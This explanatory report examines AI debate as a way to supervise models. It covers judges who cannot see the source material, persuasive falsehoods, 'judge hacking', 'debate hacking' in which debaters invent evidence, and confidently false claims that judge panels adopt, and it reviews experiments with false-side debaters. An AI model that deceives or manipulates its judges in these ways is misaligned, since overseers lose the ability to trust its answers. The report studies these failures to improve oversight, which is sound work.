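# Fluent but False Arguments in AI Debate, and Judges Who Cannot See the Evidence

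## How debate before a judge works, and what hiding the evidence is meant to do

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. Two models argue for different answers to a question. A judge, who may be a person or another model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Developers then use the verdict to pick an answer or to train the models. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of research on scalable oversight, which studies ways to give accurate feedback to systems that know more, or can do more, than the people giving it.

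Language models are ordinarily trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards whatever they rate highly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training may teach the model merely to sound truthful. Debate gives the rater a second model that is rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes.

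The judge still has to decide from prose, though, and a model can describe an invented fact as fluently as a real one. One response is to hide the source material (the story, image or set of documents the question is about) from the judge. The case that this helps the judge depends on how the debate game works.

### From question to reward

In its original form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
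2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing". In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the February weather, because the debate follows a single line of objection and reply. The hope is that if both sides pick their strongest points, the judge can infer from that line which answer the full set of arguments would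 support.

Most later experiments change the second step. In the original game, the debaters choose which answers to defend and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Later experimenters usually assign one debater a correct answer and the other an incorrect one, so they can see whether false arguments win.

The judge's verdict determines the reward used to train the debaters. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a report on experiments at the AI company Anthropic, describes a judge model that gives answers A and B numerical scores, *s*(A) and *s*(B). The debater for A receives *s*(A) − *s*(B), and the debater for B receives *s*(B) − *s*(A). The same model plays both sides, so it learns from its wins and its losses. In a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman described the reward in terms of the judge's confidence. A judge who is 75% sure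 of A gives debater A a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one. Under the original proposal, users don't need to run a debate after training, and can ask a question and take the model's opening answer.

The reward depends on what the judge believed, not on whether it was true, so training makes the model more honest only to the extent that judges believe honest arguments over dishonest ones.

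### The hope, and what it needs

Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium (a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone), both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) give the intuition that a liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent only has to find one inconsistency.

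An example from the 2018 paper, counting prime numbers, shows the mechanism. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Bob asks how many of them are below 50. If she correctly says 15, she has committed herself to 11 in the upper half, where there are only 10, so Bob challenges that count. She must then split the upper half and give a count for each part, and Bob again picks a part with a false count. After about seven halvings, Alice is defending a claim about a single number, say that 91 is prime. The judge can see that 91 is 7 times 13, even though he or she could not have counted all the primes.

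The same reasoning gives a theorem. Let *H* be a judge who can run only fast computations (ones whose time grows as a polynomial in the size of the question *q*). Alice wins a two-step debate if she has a statement *x* that survives every possible reply *y*, or ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate with perfect play can answer every question in the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Without debaters, the same judge could answer only the questions in the class P, which is believed to be much smaller. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect trained models to reach the limit. The theorem assumes perfect players and a judge who makes no mistakes, and the practical worries about debate are mostly about what happens when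 those assumptions fail.

The debaters need to be roughly equal in strength, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Using two copies of one model mostly ensures this, but there may still be false arguments whose flaw neither copy can feasibly find. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) assumes, among other things, that the protocol avoids these "obfuscated arguments". It also requires training to get close to equilibrium. Training might fall short because a model could fail to try certain winning strategies, which would then never be reinforced. It might also cycle. Irving and colleagues imagine debaters that become honest, forget how to point out lies because they no longer practise it, and then lose to a debater that has gone back to lying.

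The judge must be able to follow the debate down to its last disputed point and decide that point correctly. One obstacle is belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. A rebuttal can also fail because it relies on something both debaters accept but the judge does not. Random errors by the judge are less worrying than systematic ones. Voudouris argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer their arguments towards a judge's blind spots. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) calls the exploitation of such biases "judge hacking".

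Finally, the question has to suit the format. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) raises the possibility that some positions are harder to defend whether or not they are true, perhaps because the arguments for them are more complicated. Other questions depend on weighing many weak pieces of evidence together, which is hard to do in a single line of objection and reply. The verdict also means little if each new speech is still changing the judge's mind when the debate ends.

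### Two good arguments, one false premise

A premise is a statement that an argument relies on but does not prove. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not they are true. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true.

Suppose the question is whether the captain in a short story knew, before sailing, that the ship's hull was cracked. One debater writes that everyone who signed the inspection report knew about the crack, that the captain signed it, and that the captain therefore knew. The other writes that everyone who spent the week before the voyage ashore was unaware of the crack, that the captain spent that week ashore, and that the captain was therefore unaware. Both arguments are valid and have the same form (every F is G; the captain is F; so the captain is G), and neither is better written. But in the story the captain never left the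 ship, so the second debater made up the week ashore.

The two conclusions contradict each other, so the arguments cannot both be sound. The judge can infer that at least one premise is false, but not which one from the wording alone.

The model may have put the week ashore into its argument because it muddled a long text. That would be hallucination, a false statement that a model produces by mistake, with no aim to mislead. It would be deception if the model represented the story correctly but wrote the falsehood anyway because it helped its side. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with the example of a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack the facts, it may have learned to agree with users, or it may have a goal that the user's false belief serves. These cases "produce identical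 outputs". To tell them apart, a researcher needs evidence from outside the statement, which a judge with only a transcript doesn't have, such as whether the behaviour changes with the incentives, what the model's written reasoning contains, or what its internal activity represents.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is a kind of deception. Shi and colleagues say it is, because it too leaves people with false beliefs. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, separate the two, on the grounds that deception benefits the system while hallucination reflects a lack of capability and brings no benefit. The narrower sense of deception, in which the model has the right answer and misleads anyway, is more useful for debate. But in debate training, hallucination can benefit the system too. An invented fact that sways the judge gets the same reward as a deliberate lie, so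 training can reinforce a lucky error until the model makes errors of that kind regularly. In either case, the opponent has to show that the claim is false.

Misleading arguments are harder for an opponent to expose when the debater says nothing false. Besides fabrication, Shi and colleagues describe omission and "pragmatic distortion", the use of technically true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. A debater might truthfully write that the captain slept through the inspection, but omit that the first mate told the captain about the crack at breakfast. Concluding that the captain didn't know about the crack requires the unstated premise that nobody mentioned it after the inspection. An opponent who only checks the stated facts will find nothing wrong.

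### What to keep from the judge

Experimenters always withhold the correct answer from the judge, since otherwise there would be nothing to decide. Michael and colleagues revealed it once the judge had ruled. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) recommend keeping it from the debaters too. A model that knows it is arguing for the wrong answer is more likely to give up, and in real use nobody would know which answer was wrong. Experimenters may also hide who the debaters are. Michael and colleagues, whose debaters were mostly people, concealed their identities until the end. They also showed each round's speeches only when both were in, so that a delay wouldn't reveal the dishonest debater, who often took longer to write.

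Hiding the source material is a different kind of restriction because it removes evidence about the question itself. In this report, a "context-blind judge" is one who sees the question and the debate but not the source material. This arrangement has no settled name. Michael and colleagues use the term "information-asymmetric debates", and the Anthropic update calls its task "Hidden Passage". The shorter term "blind judge" could be confusing, because in the Anthropic update it means a judge who sees only the question and the two answers, not the debate.

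Hiding the evidence is partly meant to make debaters state their premises. A judge who has read the story can answer from memory, and Khan and colleagues note that when judge and debaters share the same knowledge, the judge can disregard the transcript entirely. A context-blind judge can credit a debater only for facts the debater has stated. If an argument depends on the captain having signed the report, for example, the debater has to say that he signed it.

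Stated premises also give the opponent something definite to attack. If a debater claims that the captain spent the week ashore, the opponent can check the story and contradict the claim if it is false, which is harder to do with a vague claim that the captain "seems unaware throughout." The opponent, who has full access to the evidence and is rewarded for finding mistakes, does the checking that the judge no longer can. The intended effect, according to Michael and colleagues, is that neither debater can get away with a claim that its opponent can convincingly refute in the judge's eyes, so training should teach models not to make such claims.

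Designers of these experiments most directly state a more practical reason for hiding the evidence. Debate is meant for supervising models that are more capable than their judges, and such models barely existed in 2018. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, so that knowing more would stand in for thinking better. In their own trial, they hid an image from the judge and let the debaters reveal a few of its pixels. Michael and colleagues used fictional stories for the same purpose, so that judges could not rely on general knowledge.

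Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, object that this judge is only "artificially" limited. Future systems will probably surpass people in mathematics, logic and much else, so the gap between debater and judge in an experiment should ideally come from ability as well as information. An hour's reading could let a judge follow every argument about a hidden story, but having all the documents might not help someone judge a proof far beyond their training. Carro and colleagues therefore pair strong debater models with weaker models or non-expert people as judges, and hide no text. The objection limits what an experiment with a hidden story can show about supervising superhuman systems. It does not affect the other two reasons for hiding the text, which concern how a false premise comes to light, because that matters whether the judge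 lacks information or ability.

A context-blind judge cannot check a premise directly. If one debater writes that the captain was ashore and the other writes that the captain was aboard, the judge has only their two assertions to go on. The prime-counting game worked because it ended in a number the judge could test, but in a debate about hidden evidence, the designers have to give the judge something to test. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if the coin is never revealed. They therefore require that debaters be able to show the judge small pieces of the source material that cannot be faked. In debates about texts, debaters usually do this with quotations that a program has checked against the original.

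This helps only partly. The debaters choose the pieces, and a genuine quotation can mislead. If both debaters believe the same false thing, which is a real possibility when they are copies of one model, neither will challenge it. A judge who has never seen the story then has little chance of noticing the error, though a judge who could read it might.

### What to compare a debate with

To find out whether the opponent adds anything, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. The consultant argues for the correct answer half of the time and for the incorrect one the other half. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, intending it as a worst case of RLHF, with one persuasive expert whom the judge has no reason to trust. An opponent might matter especially to a judge who cannot see the evidence. Khan and colleagues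 observe that when a consultant produces no evidence against its own answer, the judge can hardly tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant is wrong half the time. They also compare debate with a judge who answers alone, once without the source material and once with it.

These comparisons often use two measures: judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer, and win rate, the share of debates that a particular debater wins, whether or not its answer is correct. For consultancy, researchers average accuracy over cases where the consultant is assigned the correct answer and cases where it is assigned a wrong one, so a judge who believes every consultant scores 100% on the first half, 0% on the second and 50% overall. Because some answers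 are easier to defend than others, Khan and colleagues have two debaters swap sides and average the results. They call the debater that wins more than half the time more persuasive.

A debater's win rate can be unrelated to the judge's accuracy. Two copies of the same model, swapping sides, will each win about half their debates however accurate the judge is. Researchers can compute a win rate without knowing the right answers, so they can use it where nobody has them, but a win rate alone doesn't show whether the winning answers are true. Measuring judge accuracy does require the right answers, and it can also make a protocol look better than it is. Khan and colleagues point out that if a model concedes whenever it has the wrong side, the judge will be right every time without having had to see through any false arguments.

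## Confident false answers that beat plain true ones

When a judge has only a transcript, one side may sound surer than the other. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, measured how often the surer side wins when it is wrong. Their questions are about general knowledge rather than a story or document that could be hidden from the judge, so the judge has only two short texts and what it learned in training.

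### An emphatic falsehood against a neutral truth

The questions come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It pairs each correct answer with several plausible wrong ones. One agent receives the correct answer and explains it, under instructions to stay objective and avoid persuasive techniques. Another receives a wrong answer and defends it forcefully and emotionally, under instructions to admit no doubt and mention no contrary evidence. Both have the same word limit, and neither can reply to the other. A judge then reads the two texts in random order, picks the one it thinks is correct, gives a one-sentence reason and rates its confidence from 1 (a random guess) to 5 (absolute certainty).

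One question is whether sharks can get cancer. The correct answer is that they can. The persuasive answer is "Absolutely not", and the reason given is that sharks have a unique immune system. Nobody in the experiment is assigned to question that reason.

The same model plays all three roles. Agarwal and Khanna used five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and raised the word limit from 30 to 300 in steps of 30.

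Their basic measure is the persuasion override rate (POR), the share of the *N* questions on which the judge picks the false answer:

POR = (number of verdicts for the false answer) ÷ *N*

This is just 1 minus judge accuracy. The confidence-weighted version (CW-POR) gives each verdict a weight *c*, the judge's confidence in it:

CW-POR = (sum of *c* over verdicts for the false answer) ÷ (sum of *c* over all verdicts)

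The researchers calculate the judge's confidence, *c*, by multiplying two numbers. The first is the judge's rating divided by 5. To get the second, they try "Answer A" and "Answer B" separately as endings to the judge's prompt, compute the probability the model assigns to each, rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1, and take the larger. If the judge gives a rating of 4 and the larger rescaled probability is 0.92, *c* is 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

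Here are both measures on five invented verdicts:

| Question | Answer picked | Rating ÷ 5 | Larger probability | Confidence *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 2 | True | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 3 | True | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 4 | False | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | False | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The judge picks the false answer two times out of five, so the POR is 0.40. Its confidences add up to 3.00, and the two mistakes account for 1.50 of that, so the CW-POR is 0.50. The CW-POR is higher than the POR because this judge is, on average, more confident in its mistakes than in its correct verdicts. Halving its confidence in the two mistakes would lower the CW-POR to 0.75 ÷ 2.25, or 0.33, and leave the POR at 0.40.

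The CW-POR equals the POR multiplied by the judge's average confidence when wrong and divided by its average confidence overall. Because only relative confidence matters, a judge equally unsure of all its verdicts gets the same CW-POR as one equally certain of them all, if they make the same number of mistakes. A judge that makes many hesitant mistakes can therefore have a high CW-POR, though Agarwal and Khanna read a high score as a sign that the judge is confidently wrong.

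### Which models gave way, and to what

The five models behaved differently as the answers grew longer. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, kept a comparatively low and steady CW-POR, but it still tended to be fairly confident when it picked a false answer. Mistral 7B did worse once the word limit passed 120, and it was about equally confident whether it was right or wrong. Granite 3.2 8B also showed similar confidence either way, and its CW-POR followed a shallow U, lowest at middle lengths. Llama 3.2's CW-POR had the same shape. Llama 3.2 and Qwen 14B both became less confident in their wrong verdicts as the answers got longer, but they kept giving them.

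Most models did best when answers ran to between 90 and 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers leave out details the judge needs and that longer ones bury them in rhetoric. They made this guess after seeing the results and did not test it. They were also surprised that most models had a higher CW-POR on ordinary questions than on those the benchmark labels adversarial, although Mistral 7B and Qwen 14B showed the opposite pattern. Perhaps a plain-looking question gives a judge less reason to suspect a trick.

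How much of this is persuasion is hard to tell. One question asks for the name of a historic Spanish football club that wears white and black, helped to found La Liga and is called "Real" something. The correct answer is Real Union, and the persuasive agent argues for the far more famous Real Madrid. A judge that picks Real Madrid may have been persuaded, or it may have already believed that answer, but the POR counts every mistake as an override. Separating the two would require the same judge's verdicts on the bare answers, without any arguments, which Agarwal and Khanna do not report.

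The comparison also favours the false side, since only that side may try to persuade. The study therefore shows the effect a difference in style can have, but provides little evidence on whether falsehood has an advantage when both sides argue as well as they can. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), which tests models that mark maths solutions, isolates style better because it presents the same solution with and without persuasive wording. It reports that none of the judge models was robust to the added wording. The most effective technique exploited the judges' preference for text that seems internally consistent.

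Neither experiment lets anyone reply, and some evidence suggests that this matters. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B as judges of claims about Covid and the climate. A lone consultant arguing confidently for the wrong side cut both judges' accuracy sharply. With a debater on each side, accuracy was steadier, although GPT-4o's verdicts still depended partly on whether the correct debater spoke first. A lone consultant arguing for the right side helped more than a debate did, so adding an opponent reduced both the harm from a wrong consultant and the benefit from a right one.

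People can be just as easy to sway. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer two-choice questions in science, logic and probability, discuss some of them with an AI adviser, and then answer again. Among participants who never learned the correct answers, a consistently wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the time. The researchers conclude that the two advisers were equally persuasive. When participants did learn the correct answer after each conversation, the wrong adviser persuaded them 21% of the time and the right one 67%. True arguments had an advantage only among people who were already very confident in their first answer. No opponent challenged the adviser here either, and common sense was little help because the researchers had picked questions on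 which intuition fails (a trial group got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing).

### Arguing for what one does not believe

The false side in these experiments sounded confident because it was told to. Debate's advocates hope that lying is a disadvantage in itself, even when both sides have the same instructions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked for this disadvantage in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, a study that preceded their work on judge hacking. They point out that a debater assigned the wrong answer isn't lying if it believes that answer, so a test of whether lies are harder to defend has to establish what the debaters believe.

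The researchers put 300 moral dilemmas and other subjective questions to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered every question five times and then answered reworded versions. The researchers kept the 145 questions that each of the four models answered consistently. They use "belief" to mean only a position that a model takes consistently, and they call their measure of it relatively weak.

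Every pair of models then debated every question, with each model arguing both sides. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words, and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged. To summarise the verdicts, the researchers used Elo ratings, a system familiar from chess. A debater rated *E*₁ should beat one rated *E*₂ with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

so equal ratings mean even odds, and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. When both debaters wrote their speeches at the same time, o3 came top with +110.7 and Gemini came bottom with −88.3, a gap that predicts a win for o3 about 76% of the time. It actually won 80% of their debates. The researchers then rated each model twice, once for debates in which it argued for its belief and once for debates in which it argued against it. All four models rated higher when they argued for what they believed.

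A second test suggested the opposite. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it, without being told which was which. It tended to find the arguments against the model's belief clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Differences this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Those arguments also contained slightly more attacks on the opponent. Carro and colleagues note that people who lie often produce longer and more elaborate stories, which a reader may take for quality, but they doubt that the comparison applies to AI.

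There may be a simpler explanation for both results. Haiku tended to pick the same position whoever defended it. On average, it did so in 84.5% of its verdicts when speeches were simultaneous and 85.9% when the debaters took turns. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's own opinions played a substantial role. If those opinions usually matched the debaters', a model arguing for its belief would win more often without arguing any better. Such a match seems likely on questions where most models presumably agree, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have. A model on the unpopular side would have to work harder, and its arguments might then look better to a reader comparing them for clarity and evidence. This is conjecture, since the researchers did not measure Haiku's opinions, but it weakens their conclusion that the study supports the idea that lies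 are harder to defend.

The questions have no agreed answers, so the study cannot measure how accurate the judge was, but it does suggest that a judge should be careful about treating good writing as a sign of sincerity. An argument scores well on evidence if it cites convincing facts and examples, and GPT-5-chat could use only its own knowledge to tell real ones from invented ones.

The outcome did not depend only on the arguments. When debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second in five of the six pairings, by far more than chance would explain. Models that could choose a side often switched to the judge's when told that the judge disagreed with them, but they rarely abandoned their own position when they knew nothing about the judge. They had not been trained on this judge's verdicts, and such training can strengthen these habits.

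### False claims that a panel of judges adopts

A panel of judges might catch a false claim that gets past a single judge. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of panel on choosing the better of two answers to a user's question. In the first, three different models judge separately and the researchers combine their verdicts. In the second, called ChatEval, copies of a single model play a critic, a psychologist and a scientist, and discuss the answers before deciding. All of the panelists are judges, and none is assigned to oppose the others.

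Feng and colleagues measured the share of answer pairs for which the verdict changed when the two answers swapped places (lower is better). Judging separately helped a little, and on easy comparisons a panel of weaker models scored 0.116, against 0.133 for its best member. Discussion mostly made verdicts less consistent. With discussion, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters went from 0.129 to 0.334 on easy comparisons and from 0.386 to 0.651 on hard ones. A 30-billion-parameter version also got worse on easy comparisons, from 0.180 to 0.261, but improved on hard ones, from 0.649 to 0.518. These figures measure consistency, and a judge can be consistently wrong, although the less consistent models in the study also tended to make more errors.

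One reason the researchers offer is "persuasive hallucinations", in which a panel member makes a false claim in a confident, well-structured way and the others accept it. In their example, two assistants have answered a question about tektites, pieces of natural glass that form when a meteorite impact melts rock. The first assistant writes that the Chicxulub impact, 66 million years ago, produced some of them, a link that geologists widely accept. Alice, the critic, replies that there is no scientific evidence for this and that the answer violates "empirical standards". Bob, the psychologist, agrees that the first assistant has made factual errors and praises the clarity of the second. Carol, the scientist, repeats the false correction. In the next round, Alice cites the panel's agreement as support for her claim, and the panel picks the worse answer.

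Alice had no side to defend, so this looks like hallucination rather than deception. Feng and colleagues blame her dominant, professional tone for the others' agreement, but the transcript doesn't establish that. Alice, Bob and Carol are copies of one model, so Bob and Carol may have had the same false belief from the start. Asking each of them about Chicxulub before the discussion would have helped to show whether they did. This matters for debate because a reward for finding mistakes would encourage an opponent to challenge Alice only if the opponent didn't share her belief.

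### The most a judge can learn from a transcript

A better judge would have avoided some of these errors, but some debate transcripts contain too little information for any judge to decide reliably. The derivation below uses a standard result from statistics to work out this limit exactly. Its application to debate, including all the numbers, is this report's own illustration, not an experimental finding.

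Suppose that answers A and B are equally likely to be right, that the judge knows nothing else about the question, and that the debaters' strategies are fixed. Let *P*_A(*t*) be the probability that the debate produces transcript *t* when A is right, and *P*_B(*t*) the probability that it produces the same transcript when B is right. If the judge answers A after reading *t*, that choice adds ½*P*_A(*t*) to the judge's overall accuracy. Answering B adds ½*P*_B(*t*). The best possible judge picks whichever is larger, for every transcript:

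best accuracy = ½ × Σ max(*P*_A(*t*), *P*_B(*t*))

The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the difference between them. Added up over all transcripts, *P*_A and *P*_B each come to 1, so the formula becomes

best accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV, where TV = ½ × Σ |*P*_A(*t*) − *P*_B(*t*)|

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much the transcripts differ depending on which answer is right. It is 0 if each transcript is equally likely in both cases, so that the judge can only guess, and 1 if no transcript could occur in both cases, so that the judge can always be right.

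Suppose the debater on the false side gets caught in 30% of debates, the debater on the true side never does, and the remaining 70% look the same whichever answer is right. When A is right, B's defender is caught in 30% of debates, and when B is right, A's defender is caught in 30%. The distance between the two distributions of transcripts is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, so the ceiling on the judge's accuracy is 65%. Counting directly gives the same figure, because the judge is right in all of the 30% and can only guess in the other 70%, which adds 35%. With these debaters, no judge could have a persuasion override rate below 35%.

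Fluent false accusations lower the ceiling on the judge's accuracy further. Suppose that in another 10% of debates the false side makes the true side look caught, and the judge cannot tell this from a real exposure. Now 40% of debates contain an apparent exposure, and three quarters of those are real. The judge should still believe apparent exposures, and will be right in 30% of all debates by doing so. In the other 60% of debates the judge is right half the time, which adds another 30%, so the ceiling drops to 60%.

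In Agarwal and Khanna's experiment, by contrast, the ceiling was probably close to 100%. The true answer always came in a neutral tone and the false one in an emotional tone, so a judge who knew this could have been right almost every time by picking the calmer text. The models' mistakes came from reading the texts badly. Picking the calmer text would not work if both sides had the same instructions or if the false side learned to sound calm, so the calculation has to hold the strategies fixed.

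At the other extreme, the transcript may contain no information about the answer. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, prove that competitive debate can settle into this state. They treat the exchange as "cheap talk", a game theory term for messages that anyone can send freely and nobody has to back up. Each debater wants only to win, so it may say whatever sounds best for its side, whether or not that side is right. In the resulting "babbling" equilibrium, even an ideal judge does no better than without the debate. Chen and colleagues stress that this is the worst case and is compatible with experiments in which debate helps, such as those by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues.

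Real judges can do worse than if they had ignored the debate. Chen and colleagues had pairs of models argue over whether AI-written work contained an error. The debaters invented evidence, misrepresented what the task required and made overconfident claims, behavior the researchers call "debate hacking". For four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points lower at detecting errors than the better model in the pair did alone. Some of that loss may come from using a weaker model as judge, but an ideal judge would lose nothing by reading a transcript, because they could always ignore it.

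The ceiling applies only to the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters can still choose which true claims to present. Even a judge who decides correctly may therefore come away with a slanted picture of the case.

In the dispute over whether the captain was ashore, the judge's accuracy can't exceed 50% if both debaters make the same claims whatever happens in the story and offer nothing the judge can test. A checked quotation can raise that limit, because a debater can only produce one if the words are in the story.

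## Debates about a story the judge has not read

Most experiments that give a judge checked quotations have used short stories. The debaters can read the whole story, while the judge sees only their arguments and the lines they quote. Researchers at New York University ran early versions in 2022, with short written debates, and found no benefit from debate. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 did find a benefit, but they also used a different baseline, which probably explains part of the difference.

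### The stories and the questions

The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts, most of them science fiction stories from the free e-book library Project Gutenberg. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). People who had read the whole text wrote the questions about it, each with four possible answers.

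Pang and colleagues then tried every question on two groups. Five people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and another 5 seconds to answer. Three to five others read the whole text with no time limit. If most of the hurried readers got a question wrong but the careful readers agreed on its answer, it went into the "hard" half of the dataset. A fresh group of careful readers, deciding by majority vote, got 89.1% of the hard questions right, so even a judge who reads the story will make some mistakes.

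For a debate, researchers usually keep two of the four answers, the correct one and the wrong one that careful readers found most tempting. The wrong answer tends to have a few lines of apparent support in the story, so a model can argue for it without giving up.

### Short debates that did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) ran the simplest version in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 14 experienced writers, who each argued for one answer in up to 500 characters and picked one to three snippets of the story as support. The writers did not reply to each other. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question. They could look at the story, so they were not fully context-blind, but they had too little time to read it all.

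The workers judged some questions with the story alone, some with snippets added, and some with both snippets and arguments added. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. They also did best with snippets and no arguments across all the questions.

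Of the 91 workers who answered a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter had stopped trusting the arguments and ignored them. These workers did about as well as those who read the arguments. Every ten extra words in an argument made workers about 1.2 percentage points more likely to pick the answer it defended, although arguments for correct answers were no longer than those for wrong answers.

Parrish and colleagues thought that debaters might need to answer each other. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Its 16 judges were the better-performing half of a pilot group. They still had access to the story, had up to five minutes per judgment, and could decline to answer. They were right 74.8% of the time with snippets alone, 72.8% with arguments added, and 72.2% with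 counter-arguments as well, differences small enough to be chance. When the researchers increased the penalty for a wrong answer, judges declined more often, and they were wrong about 13% of the time with or without arguments.

Poor writing does not explain the result. Raters gave every type of argument an average of more than 7 out of 10, and most counter-arguments addressed the opposing argument. Writers defending a correct answer mostly pointed to facts in the story, while those defending a wrong one sometimes lied or took facts out of context. In one story, an alien ship carries off a group of people, and the question is what the ship mainly cares about. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters. In the wrong answer, the masters are bounty hunters, whom the story never mentions. The writer defending it quoted a real line, in which the ship worries about its passengers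 arriving damaged, and argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed.

Both studies compared arguments with lines that writers for both sides had picked out of the story, which are quite useful on their own. The results suggest that arguments add little once a judge has those lines and can search the text. They don't show whether an opponent protects a judge from a single persuasive liar.

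### People arguing before people

Michael and colleagues tested that by comparing debate with consultancy. Judges never got to read the story, and they decided when each session ended. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges, including 12 members of the university's debate team and six of the researchers. Between February and August 2023, they completed 154 debates and 96 consultancies. People also judged 87 debates and 76 consultancies in which GPT-4 argued.

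On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be quotation, and a consultant could write twice as much. After every round the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to go on. The judge's score was

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who asked for two more rounds and ended 90% sure of the correct answer would score −0.25. Ending 90% sure of the wrong answer would give −3.42. Stopping at once and calling it even would give −1.

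Judges were right in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the human consultancies, a gap that chance would produce about one time in 25. They had little to go on beforehand, since in 91% of debates they started out between 45% and 55% sure. Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer marked as correct. On average, judges saw only 3.5% of the story in debates and 5.8% in consultancies. Their average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. On this scale, judges facing a consultant would have scored better on average if they had stopped immediately and said 50%.

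When GPT-4 argued instead of humans, debate lost its advantage over consultancy: judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 consultants were less convincing when they defended the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, but only 74% of the time when GPT-4 defended the right answer. Human consultants defending the wrong answer, by contrast, fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 also quoted less than half as much as the human debaters, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repeated.

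The human result calls for some caution. The researchers added consultancy only in June, so the debate and consultancy sessions did not run side by side or with the same mix of people. They partly controlled for this, but a replication with random assignment would be more convincing.

### How a program checks a quotation

Michael and colleagues highlighted word-for-word quotations so that judges could recognise them. Language models type out their quotations themselves, and a program has to check them. The version that Khan and colleagues used works like this:

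1. The debater puts a tag at each end of any passage it presents as a quotation.
2. The program removes punctuation and capital letters from the passage and from the story.
3. It searches the story for exactly that string of words.
4. If it finds the string, it changes the tags to mark the quotation as verified. If not, it marks the quotation as unverified. It does not check passages without tags.
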